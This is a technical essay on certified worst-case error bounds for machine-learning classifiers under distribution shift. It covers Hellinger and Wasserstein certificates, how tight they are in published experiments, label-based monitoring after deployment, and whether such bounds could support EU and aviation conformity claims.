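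*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) reduces the number of true labels needed by having a second model label the rest of the data. Suppose the second model's labels imply an 8% error rate on a large unlabelled set. On a small set with true labels, they imply 7%, but the true rate is 9%. Adding the 2-point difference to the 8% gives an estimate of 10%. The false-alarm guarantee holds however poor the second model is, though a poor one doesn't save many labels. *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (2024) uses no deployment labels. According to Zhang and colleagues, such methods depend on hard-to-validate assumptions about the deployed model's calibration (how well its stated confidence matches its accuracy).

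Monitoring can't prevent the errors that occur before the alarm. If the error rate jumps to 15% against a tolerated 10%, the alarm needs at least 245 labels on average for δ = 5%, by the formula above. An operator who labels a fixed 1% of cases would need about 24,500 cases to collect them, and the model would get about 3,700 of those cases wrong. Labelling every case as soon as recent results look bad shortens the delay. But Cao proves that any rule that uses only past labels to choose which cases to label must, in the worst case, also wait for its next label, which takes about 100 cases at a 1% rate.

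Cao's remedy uses unlabelled data to detect changes in the inputs, which is a more modest task than certifying a distance. A detected change triggers intensive labelling, and only the labels can raise an alarm. The drawback is that a harmless change in the inputs can make the system request nearly every label. A parallel rule based on past labels catches increases in error that occur without a change in the inputs.

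Before first use there are no losses to monitor, so a sequential test can't support the decision to deploy. The absence of an alarm also doesn't show that the loss is low, because the test's guarantee limits false alarms but not missed ones. The operator can combine the test with a certificate by using the certified error as the tolerated level. With 500 errors in 10,000 test photographs and a Hellinger radius of 0.1, the 99% certificate was 13.7%. If the operator sets that level in the test of Timans and colleagues, with δ = 5%, and an alarm occurs, they can conclude with at least 94% confidence that the deployment distribution has been outside the ball at some point. The certificate then no longer supports continued use.

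## How tight the bounds are

Even if an operator could measure exactly how far the deployment distribution lies from the test distribution, the certificate at that radius would usually be higher than the model's loss in use, for up to three reasons. The formula may overstate the worst case over the ambiguity set, an error called *slack*. The certificate also includes a *sampling allowance* because the test set is finite. The ambiguity set has *breadth*, meaning that it contains distributions on which the model's loss is higher than on the one that occurs.

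The photograph example shows how much each source of excess adds to the bound. Tripling the share of night photographs, a Hellinger distance of 0.164, raises the error rate from 5% to 9.4%. The table starts from 9.4% and adds one source at a time, for a test set of 10,000 photographs and 99% confidence.

| | Error rate | Increase in points |
|---|---|---|
| After the actual change | 9.4% | |
| Worst mix of day, dusk and night at the same distance | 10.2% | 0.8 |
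| Worst distribution of any kind at the same distance | 19.6% | 9.4 |
| The same, with the exact binomial limit for the test set | 20.5% | 0.9 |
| The same, with the confidence limits that Weber and colleagues use | 22.5% | 2.0 |

Breadth accounts for 10.2 of the 13.1 points and the sampling allowance for 2.9. Slack adds nothing, because the Hellinger formula is exact for error rates. Most of the breadth comes from distributions on which the model makes more errors within each kind of photograph, and its error rates within each kind did not rise here.

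### Large classifiers under Hellinger shifts

The main experiments on tightness appeared in 2022 and used models that are small by current standards. Weber and colleagues certified four classifiers: EfficientNet-B7 on ImageNet, DenseNet-121 on CIFAR-10, BERT on 2,000 Yelp reviews, and DeBERTa on 10,000 sentence pairs from SNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another. They bounded each classifier's error rate and its Jensen–Shannon loss, a smooth score that compares the predicted probabilities with the correct answer. They also certified the AUC of two-class models that distinguished water ouzels from stoves and birds from horses. All the certificates hold with 99% confidence.

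The ImageNet result is described as the first non-vacuous certificate of its kind at that scale, but non-vacuous only means that the bound is below the maximum loss. For a classifier that errs on 16% of its test images, the exact worst-case error rate is 28% at a Hellinger radius of 0.1 and reaches 50% at about 0.26.

The sampling allowance matters more for the small Yelp test set. In the earlier example with 5% error and a radius of 0.1, cutting the test set from 10,000 examples to 2,000 raises the certificate from 15.3% to 18.4% with the paper's confidence limits, but only from 13.7% to 14.8% with exact binomial limits. An assessor can remove much of this allowance by using the exact limits, without collecting more data.

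### Resampled class mixes

The 100,000 random class mixes mentioned earlier test the certificates against actual shifts. Weber and colleagues thinned out some classes, removed others and added classes that the original mix lacked, then computed the Hellinger distance and error rate for each. The certificates held but stayed clearly above the measured error rates.

Random sampling may have missed the worst mix, but the paper points out that the certificate also covers shifts that change more than the class frequencies. This broader coverage probably accounts for most of the gap when the mix contains only existing classes. Suppose five of ten equally common classes have a 3% error rate and the other five 7%. At a Hellinger distance of 0.227, the worst class mix has an error rate of 6.2%, while the certificate is 27%. A perfect search for the worst mix would therefore close about one of the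 22 points between the original 5% error rate and the certificate.

Removing classes widens the gap further. If five of the ten classes disappear, the distance is 0.54 and the certificate bounds the error rate at 72%, but the actual rate can at most double, to 10%. Adding new classes brings the error rate closer to the certificate because the model may always be wrong on them. If new classes make up 10% of the data and the model gets them all wrong, its error rate is 14.5%, against a certificate of 27%.

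Weber and colleagues also mention that class mixes are hard to sample when there are many classes. A random mix of ImageNet's thousand classes averages over so many classes that its error rate barely changes. If the class error rates average 16% with a standard deviation of 15 points, and every mix is equally likely, a random mix typically has an error rate within half a point of 16%. But it lies about 0.34 from the original mix, and the certificate at that distance is 61%. Random mixes therefore can't show whether such a certificate is tight.

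### Coloured digits

Another experiment gave much closer agreement. The researchers coloured handwritten digits from 0 to 4 green and those from 5 to 9 red, and trained a classifier to tell the groups apart. It learned to use the colour, so it was right on the training data and failed when the colours were swapped. They then mixed images with the original and swapped colours in varying proportions, and described the certificates for the error rate and the AUC as "quite tight".

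The experiment's design almost guarantees a tight bound on the error rate. If a share γ of the images keeps the original colours and the model makes no errors on those, the worst-case error rate at the resulting Hellinger distance is exactly 1 − γ. If the model also gets every recoloured image wrong, its actual error rate is 1 − γ too, so the mixture is the worst distribution in the ball. With 10% recoloured images, both error rates are 10%.

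The experiment confirms that the bound is attainable, and it reasonably represents a model that relies on a misleading cue. It doesn't show that the bound is tight for ordinary shifts, in which the model still gets most of the new inputs right.

### Wasserstein certificates as networks grow

Weber and colleagues also compared their certificate with two based on Wasserstein distance: the smoothness method of Sinha and colleagues, and a bound that Cranko and colleagues derived in 2021 from the model's Lipschitz constant. The comparison used the two-dimensional points mentioned earlier, in clouds centred at (2, 0) and (−2, 0). The shift moves every point by the same vector, whose length determines the distance each certificate uses, so the researchers could plot all three certificates against that length.

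The experiments used small networks with smooth activations, first widening a network with two hidden layers, then adding layers at a fixed width of four. Both Wasserstein certificates loosened as the networks grew, and the smoothness certificate soon became vacuous as the shift got larger. The Hellinger certificate hardly changed.

These Wasserstein bounds are mostly slack, and by the formulas in the paper's appendix, the slack grows with the number of layers and how much each layer can stretch distances. If no layer can stretch distances, the limit on how quickly the loss's slope can change is 0.315 times the number of layers, plus 0.5. The smoothness certificate adds at least this limit times the squared length of the shift. The certificate becomes vacuous, exceeding the maximum loss of 1, at a shift length of 0.83 with three layers and 0.52 with ten. If each of three layers can double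 distances, it becomes vacuous at 0.12.

The comparison makes the smoothness certificate look somewhat weaker than it is. For squared distance, half the penalty that the appendix prescribes is enough to guarantee a single peak. With that smaller penalty, the certificate would cover shifts up to about 1.4 times as long, although the bound would still loosen with depth.

The Hellinger certificate is loose in this example too, because it covers a broad set of distributions. A straight line midway between the two clouds misclassifies 2.3% of the points. Moving all points one unit towards one cloud's centre raises this to 8.0%, while moving them one unit parallel to the line leaves it unchanged. The certified error rate is 36% in both cases, because the Hellinger distance depends on the length of the shift, not its direction.

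The ranking of the methods may also change with other data. For the miscalibrated sensor, a Wasserstein certificate would be better if the assessor could prove a small enough Lipschitz constant.

### Noise and image transformations

Kumar and colleagues used their noise method to certify ResNet-110 classifiers on CIFAR-10 against changes in colour, in hue, and in brightness and saturation. Each certificate used 100,000 samples. If these were independent, the allowance for sampling error would be only about a third of a percentage point at an accuracy near 87% and 99.9% confidence. But CIFAR-10 has 10,000 test images, so the samples must have reused test images or included training images. With 10,000 independent images, the allowance would be about one percentage point, which is still small.

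For colour shifts, the best-known setting in the paper trains with a noise level of 0.8 and then runs the classifier with a noise level of 10. At that level, doubling the red and halving the green, as in the earlier example, lowers the guaranteed accuracy by 5.6 points. The noise is extreme, since one standard deviation multiplies a colour channel by about a thousand. After rescaling, usually only one of the three channels remains visible.

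An alternative scheme picks one colour channel at random, scales it to full brightness and sets the other two to zero, so that colour shifts don't change the resulting image. Its certified accuracy was therefore the same, 87.1%, at every Wasserstein radius. Randomly rotating the hue gave a constant 87.9%. These bounds have no slack, and the breadth of the ball doesn't lower them, because the system has the same accuracy on every distribution in the ball.

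For brightness and saturation, the noise is uniform over a range of 12 units, and each unit of average change lowers the guarantee by 8.3 points.

The paper plots these guarantees beside the accuracy, measured under random transformations, of classifiers without added noise at test time. The certified accuracy is often higher than the ordinary classifier's measured accuracy. This is a good argument for the noisy system, but it doesn't measure tightness, which is the gap between the certified and measured accuracy of the same system, because the two curves describe different systems.

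A separate experiment on "unlearnable" data does allow that comparison. The researchers altered training images so that an ordinary classifier trained on them would do well on altered images and badly on unaltered ones. The theorem limits how far the noisy classifier's accuracy can differ between altered and unaltered images. With a noise level of 0.4, it permits a difference of up to 20 points at an average alteration of 0.2 and up to 47 points at 0.5. The two measured accuracies were similar, even for large alterations, though the noise substantially reduced both.

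Part of this excess is slack, because the function ψ, which sets the permitted drop, has to hold for every network and every level of accuracy. Suppose a classifier with noise level 0.5 gets each image right in 99% of noisy draws. At a radius of 0.5, ψ guarantees 61% accuracy. The standard inequality from per-input certification guarantees 74% because it uses the 99% for each image, but it needs many noisy draws per image.

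The noisy classifiers were also attacked directly, with alterations of up to 2 units, on a tenth of the test images. The attack gives a lower limit on the worst-case error and the certificate gives an upper limit, so the certificate overstates that error by at most the difference between the two.

### Certified and measured losses in feature space

Mehra and colleagues compared certified and measured losses for models trained on some domains and tested on others. They trained on handwritten digits rotated by 0° and 15° and tested on larger rotations. In other experiments, they trained on cartoons and sketches and tested on art and photographs. They measured the distance between the network's features for the training domains and for each new domain, and their method, Cert-DG, estimated the worst-case loss at that distance.

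The table gives the cross-entropy loss for three training methods. *Matching* reduces the Wasserstein distance between the training domains. *G2DM* instead trains the network so that a second model can't tell the domains apart. *Robust matching* adds training on worst-case examples to matching, here at the largest radius tested.

| New domain | Matching: measured | Matching: certified | G2DM: measured | G2DM: certified | Robust matching: measured | Robust matching: certified |
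|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits at 30° | 0.26 | 1.87 | 0.24 | 4.54 | 0.61 | 0.87 |
| Digits at 45° | 1.21 | 3.76 | 1.25 | 7.21 | 1.41 | 1.77 |
| Art | 0.82 | 2.63 | 1.16 | 11.57 | 0.88 | 1.53 |
| Photographs | 0.35 | 2.14 | 0.45 | 11.23 | 0.48 | 1.27 |

The certified loss is 3 to 7 times the measured loss for the matching models and 6 to 25 times for G2DM. The main cause is probably the breadth of the ball, which contains combinations of features that perhaps no real image produces. Art and photographs lie at similar distances from the training data and have similar certified losses, yet the measured loss on art is more than twice that on photographs. The certified loss also stayed well above the losses measured on corrupted images and under deliberate attacks.

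Robust training narrowed the gap, but partly because it lowered measured accuracy on digits, from 92.1% to 86.9% at 30° and from 65.6% to 54.5% at 45°. Accuracy on art rose by one percentage point.

These certified losses are too high to limit the error rate, because all of them exceed 0.69, the lowest cross-entropy a misclassified input can have. The method can also bound the error rate directly, which avoids this problem.

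The numbers are also not strict proofs, because the method computes the worst case around a finite sample without adding a confidence limit. For cross-entropy, it relies on a gradient-based search like that of Sinha and colleagues, and if the search fails to find the worst case, the certified loss will be too low.

### Certificates since 2022

Besides *C-RAG*, which applies the theory to language models, more recent papers have extended it to larger classes of network. *Optimal Control for Transformer Architectures* (2025) derives a Wasserstein bound on the test error of Lipschitz transformers. *Certified Learning under Distribution Shift* explicitly does not assume that its Lipschitz bound is tight.

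*Concave Certificates* (2026) gives Wasserstein certificates for deep networks and a bound on the gap between the loss on a sample and the true loss. This bound depends on how far probability may move, not directly on the number of examples. But by the Fournier–Guillin formula, a Wasserstein ball large enough to cover sampling error in images barely shrinks with more data.

*ODD* (2025), which estimates a model's performance on shifted data, states that bounds based on a network's complexity are often loose. It is unclear whether anyone has compared certified and measured losses for a current large model on shifted data collected in the field, so the 2022 results may not carry over to such models. However, the Hellinger formula for error rates will give the same limits for any model with the same test error.

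### A change in the mix of speakers

An example in the draft ISO standard allows an exact comparison. A speech recogniser is intended for users who are half male and half female, but is then used by speakers who are 80% male and 20% female. The draft calls the resulting change in performance a robustness concern but doesn't calculate it.

The Hellinger distance between the two mixes is

$$\sqrt{1-\big(\sqrt{0.5\times0.8}+\sqrt{0.5\times0.2}\big)}=\sqrt{1-\sqrt{0.9}}\approx0.227 .$$

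If the recogniser gets 5% of test recordings wrong, the certificate at this radius bounds its error rate at 27%. But if only the mix of male and female speakers changes, the error rate can't exceed 8%, because the share of male speakers grows by a factor of 1.6 and so no error becomes more than 1.6 times as common. The rate reaches 8% only if the recogniser gets 10% of men's recordings wrong and none of women's. If the rates are 6% for men and 4% for women, the new average is 5.6%.

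The gap between 8% and 27% comes entirely from the breadth of the set of distributions, since one distribution in the set attains 27%. On that distribution, every error is 5.4 times as common as in the test. If the recogniser errs equally often on men and women, the distribution still has a 50/50 mix of speakers, so the certificate reaches its highest value through a change unrelated to the one in ISO's example.

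The gap would remain even with a perfect test result. A recogniser that makes no errors on the test distribution still has a certified worst-case error rate of 10% at radius 0.227, because the ball includes deployments in which 10% of the recordings are of a wholly new kind. If only the mix of speakers changes, its actual error rate stays at zero.

An assessor can get the lower figure by reporting the error rates for men and women separately, each with a confidence limit. This assumes that the recogniser performs as well on new male speakers as on the men in the test. A group of men with an unfamiliar accent would break that assumption, and the 8% limit would no longer hold.

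### Where the certificates are still useful

The next table gives the exact worst-case error rate for several test error rates and Hellinger radii. The bottom row expresses each radius as a change in the shares of two groups of equal size.

| Test error rate | Radius 0.02 | Radius 0.05 | Radius 0.1 | Radius 0.227 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.4% | 1.0% | 3.0% | 12.0% |
| 1% | 1.6% | 2.9% | 5.7% | 16.8% |
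| 5% | 6.3% | 8.5% | 12.9% | 27.1% |
| 16% | 18.1% | 21.5% | 27.6% | 44.8% |
| A 50/50 split becomes | 53/47 | 57/43 | 64/36 | 80/20 |

A general certificate is most useful at small radii and low error rates. A model with 1% error stays below 3% under every shift within a radius of 0.05, including unanticipated ones. That may be enough for an application that tolerates 5% error. At a radius of 0.227, the bound for the same model rises to 16.8%, which few applications using such an accurate model would accept.

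Tight bounds on low error rates also require large test sets. If a model makes 10 errors on 10,000 examples, the measured rate is 0.1%, but the 99% upper confidence limit is 0.2%. At a radius of 0.05, using the upper limit instead of the measured rate raises the certified worst-case error from 1.0% to 1.3%.

At larger distances, the assessor has to specify the shift. With separate error rates for men and women, the limit on the overall error rate after the change to 80/20 is 8% or lower. With one colour channel chosen at random, the image classifier's certified accuracy stays at 87.1% under any colour shift in the family. Neither figure covers other changes, such as a noisier microphone or a blurred image.

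## Whether such a bound can support a conformity claim

Even a tight bound isn't enough for a conformity claim, because someone other than the developer has to be able to check that the system, as people will use it, meets a standard.

### The elements of a conformity claim

For a ladder, the requirement is that it holds a person. The criterion, which the manufacturer knows before the test, might be that it carries 150 kilograms for one minute without bending more than a stated amount. The method is repeatable because a second laboratory can load another ladder of the same model and expect the same result. The evidence covers the intended use by one adult on firm ground, but not use by two people or on a boat deck.

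Repeatability is harder to achieve for AI. Bisconti and Galisai (2026), in *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union*, point out that a model can give different outputs to the same input, and that fixing the random seed and the hardware often fails to reproduce production conditions. They would therefore call a result reproducible if the measured properties stay stable under controlled variation, and would have laboratories report confidence intervals and the variance between runs. An error rate with a confidence limit fits this definition, because randomness in the model's answers only adds to the sampling error.

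### What a harmonised standard settles

A developer that follows a standard cited in the EU's Official Journal gains a *presumption of conformity*, which Bisconti and Galisai describe as a shift in the burden of evidence. The developer can refer to a shared method that experts have already evaluated, instead of having to defend its own method in detail. Annex Z of the standard maps its requirements to specific provisions of the law, and consultants appointed by the European Commission check this mapping. A vague mapping weakens the presumption.

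A developer with a presumption of conformity still has to comply with the law. The presumption also doesn't show that an error threshold is right for a given use. Bisconti and Galisai argue that a general AI standard can't set meaningful thresholds for every sector, because a miss rate that is acceptable in content moderation would be unacceptable in medical diagnosis.

The presumption of conformity also doesn't extend to methods outside the standard. Until a cited standard covers robustness, a developer can offer a worst-case bound only as its own evidence of adequacy, and must justify its choice of distance, radius and sample. If a later standard requires only tests of named conditions, a developer won't gain the presumption with a certificate alone, even if the certificate's proof is sound.

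### A specimen claim

A developer might claim, with 99% confidence, that error is at most 10% on any distribution within Hellinger distance 0.068 of the documented test distribution. This distance is the failure radius for 5% error and a tolerance of 10%. The classifier with 500 errors in 10,000 photographs can't support the claim, because the 99% upper limit on its error rate is 5.53%, which is above 5%. The claim requires 449 errors or fewer, a result that a model with a true error rate just above 5% would achieve in fewer than one test set in a hundred.

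The claim is precise, and anyone with the system, the photographs and the labels can check it by counting the errors and applying the formula. But a laboratory that collects its own photographs by the same procedure may reach a different result. If the true error rate is 4.4%, the system passes on about two thirds of test sets of 10,000 photographs and fails on the rest.

For a conformity claim, the developer also has to set a minimum radius before the test. Any model with an upper limit below 10% has some positive failure radius, so a developer who calculates the radius afterwards can always make a true claim, and no result would count as a failure.

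Repeated testing undermines the 99% confidence. If a developer tries 20 versions of a model on the same photographs, each unfit version has up to a 1% chance of passing, and the chance that at least one passes can approach 20%. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) warned in a 2024 concept paper that reworking a model after the final test may invalidate the test set and require a new one. The developer could instead compensate by testing each of the 20 versions at 99.95% confidence.

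The specimen contains no evidence beyond the test result. Since the Hellinger bound is exact for error rates, the error stays at or below 10% throughout the ball if and only if it is at most 5% on the test distribution. The radius expresses the gap between the two percentages as an amount of shift, much as a safety factor in structural engineering expresses spare strength as a multiple of the expected load. The table shows what a minimum radius requires of a model when the application tolerates 10% error.

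| Minimum Hellinger radius | Highest error rate on the test distribution | Errors allowed in 10,000 cases at 99% confidence (nearest ten) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 8.4% | 770 |
| 0.05 | 6.2% | 560 |
| 0.068 | 5.0% | 450 |
| 0.1 | 3.2% | 280 |
| 0.15 | 1.2% | 90 |

Beyond a radius of 0.227, as in the example of the speech recogniser, even a model that makes no errors in the test fails.

### Whether the evidence covers the intended use

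The claim depends on how the developer collected the test set. Suppose the developer discarded 1% of the photographs because they were too blurred to label, and the deployed model will receive such photographs. By the formula for wholly new inputs, the deployment distribution is then 0.071 from the test distribution, which puts it outside the ball from the start of deployment. If the developer discarded 5%, the distance is 0.159.

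The 99% confidence also assumes independent draws. If the 10,000 photographs come from 100 cameras, and errors on photographs from the same camera have a correlation of 0.05, the set gives only as much information about the error rate as about 1,700 independent photographs. With 449 errors, the upper limit on the error rate is then about 5.8% instead of 5%, and the certified worst case is 11%.

Assessors cannot directly measure whether a dataset represents its source. In *MLEAP Final Report* (2024), Galibert, Belkacem and colleagues identified more than fifteen factors that influence completeness and representativeness, and tested academic methods and commercial tools on tabular, image and speech data. None of the tools isolated even a few of these factors, and all the results needed expert interpretation.

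The radius is hard to relate to the intended use. EASA has applicants define an *operational design domain*, the conditions under which the system should work. Suppose this domain includes fog, and 0.5% of the test photographs show it. In a month when half the photographs show fog, the distribution is at a Hellinger distance of 0.49 from the test distribution, far outside the ball, though every photograph is within the domain. Conversely, the ball includes distributions in which up to 0.9% of the inputs come from outside the domain. The claim must also name a period, because the average distribution over a year may lie inside the ball even if that of a single month doesn't.

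The deployed system may also differ from the one the assessor tested. In its paper, EASA distinguishes the trained model from the *inference model*, the version that runs on the target computer, and asks applicants to evaluate both on the test set and explain any difference. Suppose a compressed version gives different answers on 0.5% of the photographs. Its error rate may then be as high as 5.5%, and the worst case in the ball 10.7%, which is too high to support the claim. The developer can measure this disagreement on unlabelled photographs. EASA currently excludes systems that keep learning in use.

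### Generalisation bounds in aviation

Aviation offers the nearest precedent. Established aviation software standards rely on written requirements, and Werner (2026), in *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation*, considers them insufficient for systems whose behaviour comes from data. EASA worked on an alternative with Daedalean, an AI company. According to AIN's *Joint Machine Learning and Neural Network Study Support EASA Guidance* (2021), findings from their two studies contributed to EASA's proposed guidance. According to EASA and Daedalean's *CoDANN II* (2021), the 2020 study produced a W-shaped development process, in which developers verify the model after training and again after implementing it.

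One objective in EASA's 2024 paper is that the applicant "should provide quantifiable generalisation bounds". Such a bound limits the gap between a model's error during development and its expected error in operation. As an example, EASA gives a bound based on the *VC dimension* d, a measure of how flexible a family of models is:

$$\text{gap}\;<\;\sqrt{\frac{d\,\log(2n/d)+\log(1/\delta)}{n}},$$

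which holds with probability 1 − δ for n training examples. For a linear classifier with ten inputs, d is 11, and 10,000 examples limit the gap to about 9 points at 99% confidence. If d is 10 million, limiting the gap to 5 points takes about 35 billion examples. EASA concludes that bounds for large models are often too large without an unreasonable amount of training data.

The paper therefore also accepts bounds from the testing phase, which don't depend on the model's complexity but need a large test set. For a fixed model and 10,000 test cases, Hoeffding's inequality gives 99% confidence that the true error rate is at most about 1.5 percentage points above the measured one. Under a separate objective, applicants use the test data to verify the bounds they anticipated.

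These bounds cover only sampling error. They assume that operational data come from the same distribution as the development data, so they correspond to a certificate with radius zero. EASA deals with changed conditions through test cases, including snow, fog, out-of-domain inputs and deliberately misleading inputs. The precedent shows that a regulator will ask for a quantitative bound, but not that it will accept one over a ball of distributions.

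EASA commissioned Airbus Protect, the French testing laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis to find practical ways of meeting objectives like these, in a project called MLEAP. They worked on transcribing air traffic controllers' speech, detecting damage to aircraft, and helping drones avoid collisions. Galibert and colleagues report precise bounds on the generalisation gap for moderately sized networks but inconclusive ones for deep networks. They also warn that some measures based on the size of a network's weights correlate negatively with generalisation.

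Hellinger certificates avoid this looseness because they don't depend on the size of the network. But the project's other reservation, that bounds rest on assumptions about data quality, applies to both kinds of bound. Galibert and colleagues therefore want other evidence as well, such as hypothesis tests, simulations of different scenarios and conformal prediction, which outputs sets of answers that contain the correct answer with a guaranteed probability.

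EASA has since moved towards binding rules. In November 2025 it proposed detailed specifications in response to the part of the AI Act that contains Article 15, and AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) reports that a second proposal would follow in 2026. In June 2026 EASA opened a new issue of the concept paper for ten weeks of comment, adding reinforcement learning and symbolic AI. In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) suggests questions to ask applicants, including how they verified generalisation and robustness and how they detect data drift after deployment, but it sets no limit on tolerable drift.

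Bisconti and Galisai sketch a limit for medicine that clinicians could interpret. A sector profile, meaning a supplement to a general standard, would require a minimum sensitivity and specificity over a stated range of disease prevalence. This is a bound under label shift. Suppose a model detects 90% of sick patients and clears 95% of healthy ones. If prevalence stays between 2% and 10%, its error rate stays between 5.1% and 5.5%, but the share of its positive results that are correct ranges from 27% to 67%. A profile would therefore have to limit the quantity that matters to patients. Bisconti and Galisai propose a similar profile for automated driving that would link robustness tests to existing functional-safety standards.

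### What part a certificate could play

A certificate could serve as the main evidence because it covers changes nobody listed, works for any model, and puts the allowance for shift into a single number. Relying on it this way can be reasonable when the inputs come from a stable, well-recorded source and the operator regularly obtains labels. The argument is weak for the specimen claim, because discarding 1% of the photographs was enough to defeat that claim.

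A more cautious view is that certificates should be used only to compare models, as the draft ISO standard advises for its separability and curvature scores. For a plain error rate, certificates add nothing to the comparison because they always rank models in the same order as test error. The two rankings can differ when the loss measures severity or when the assessor limits the shift to stated variables.

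Critics can also argue that the claim creates false assurance. A buyer may read "any distribution" as "any conditions", and a proof makes the bound look authoritative even if nobody has justified its radius. The equivalent statement, that the model errs on at most 5% of cases like those in the test, would probably impress the same buyer less. Defenders can reply that reporting only the test result encourages a worse mistake, since readers tend to assume that the error rate will stay at 5% when the distribution changes.

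The evidence best supports using certificates alongside tests of named conditions. The tests measure the effect of large changes that people can foresee, and the certificates allow for small changes that they missed. An assessor can combine the two by putting a ball around each condition rather than one around the whole test distribution. The photograph classifier errs on 2% of day, 10% of dusk and 38% of night photographs. Within a Hellinger radius of 0.05 of each condition, the certified limits on these error rates are 4.5%, 14.6% and 45.0%. For the mix with three times as many night photographs, the overall limit is 13.1%, compared with 19.6% for a single ball just large enough to include that mix. The actual error rate on the mix was 9.4%.

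The combined claim is longer, and each condition needs enough test photographs for its own confidence limit. The combined claim still doesn't cover a large shift within a condition, such as night photographs from a new sensor.

### What a standard would have to specify

Bisconti and Galisai's division between general standards and sector profiles suggests that a general standard could fix the distance, the formula and the statistical method. It would have to define even the Hellinger distance exactly, because authors scale it differently. A sector profile would set the loss, the tolerated error, the averaging period and the minimum radius.

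A profile could derive the minimum radius from the distances between past sites, as described earlier. The committee would have to name the variables used to measure those distances, and the certificate should then cover only shifts in those variables.

The rules on data would have to describe how the developer samples and what it does with cases it can't use. Counting every discarded case as an error is strict but simple, and it keeps the certificate valid because the test distribution then includes those cases. If photographs from one camera or patients from one hospital resemble each other, the confidence limit has to depend on the number of cameras or hospitals as well as the number of cases. The standard would also have to state the confidence level, how to calculate the limit, and how to correct for testing several versions.

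The claim must identify the version of the system, and the standard could cap the share of cases on which the deployed version may differ from the one the assessor tested. Bisconti and Galisai want developers to define in advance which changes require a new evaluation. For the specimen, a new camera or a retrained model would be obvious triggers, and a shift in the recorded conditions would be another. If a condition made up 5% of the test photographs and now makes up more than 10%, the distribution is outside the ball, whatever else has changed, and an operator can detect this without labels. The operator would still need labelled cases to detect errors that rise while the recorded conditions stay the same.

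European committees are unlikely to settle all this quickly. In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC gave six of the most delayed AI drafts to a small drafting group, aiming to publish by the end of 2026. The European Trade Union Confederation's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) reports that the quality-management draft drew 1,288 comments and was not approved at its first public enquiry. It also mentions a ballot on a proposed ISO/IEC project for assessing the conformity of an AI system's functional correctness, the property that a certified error rate describes.
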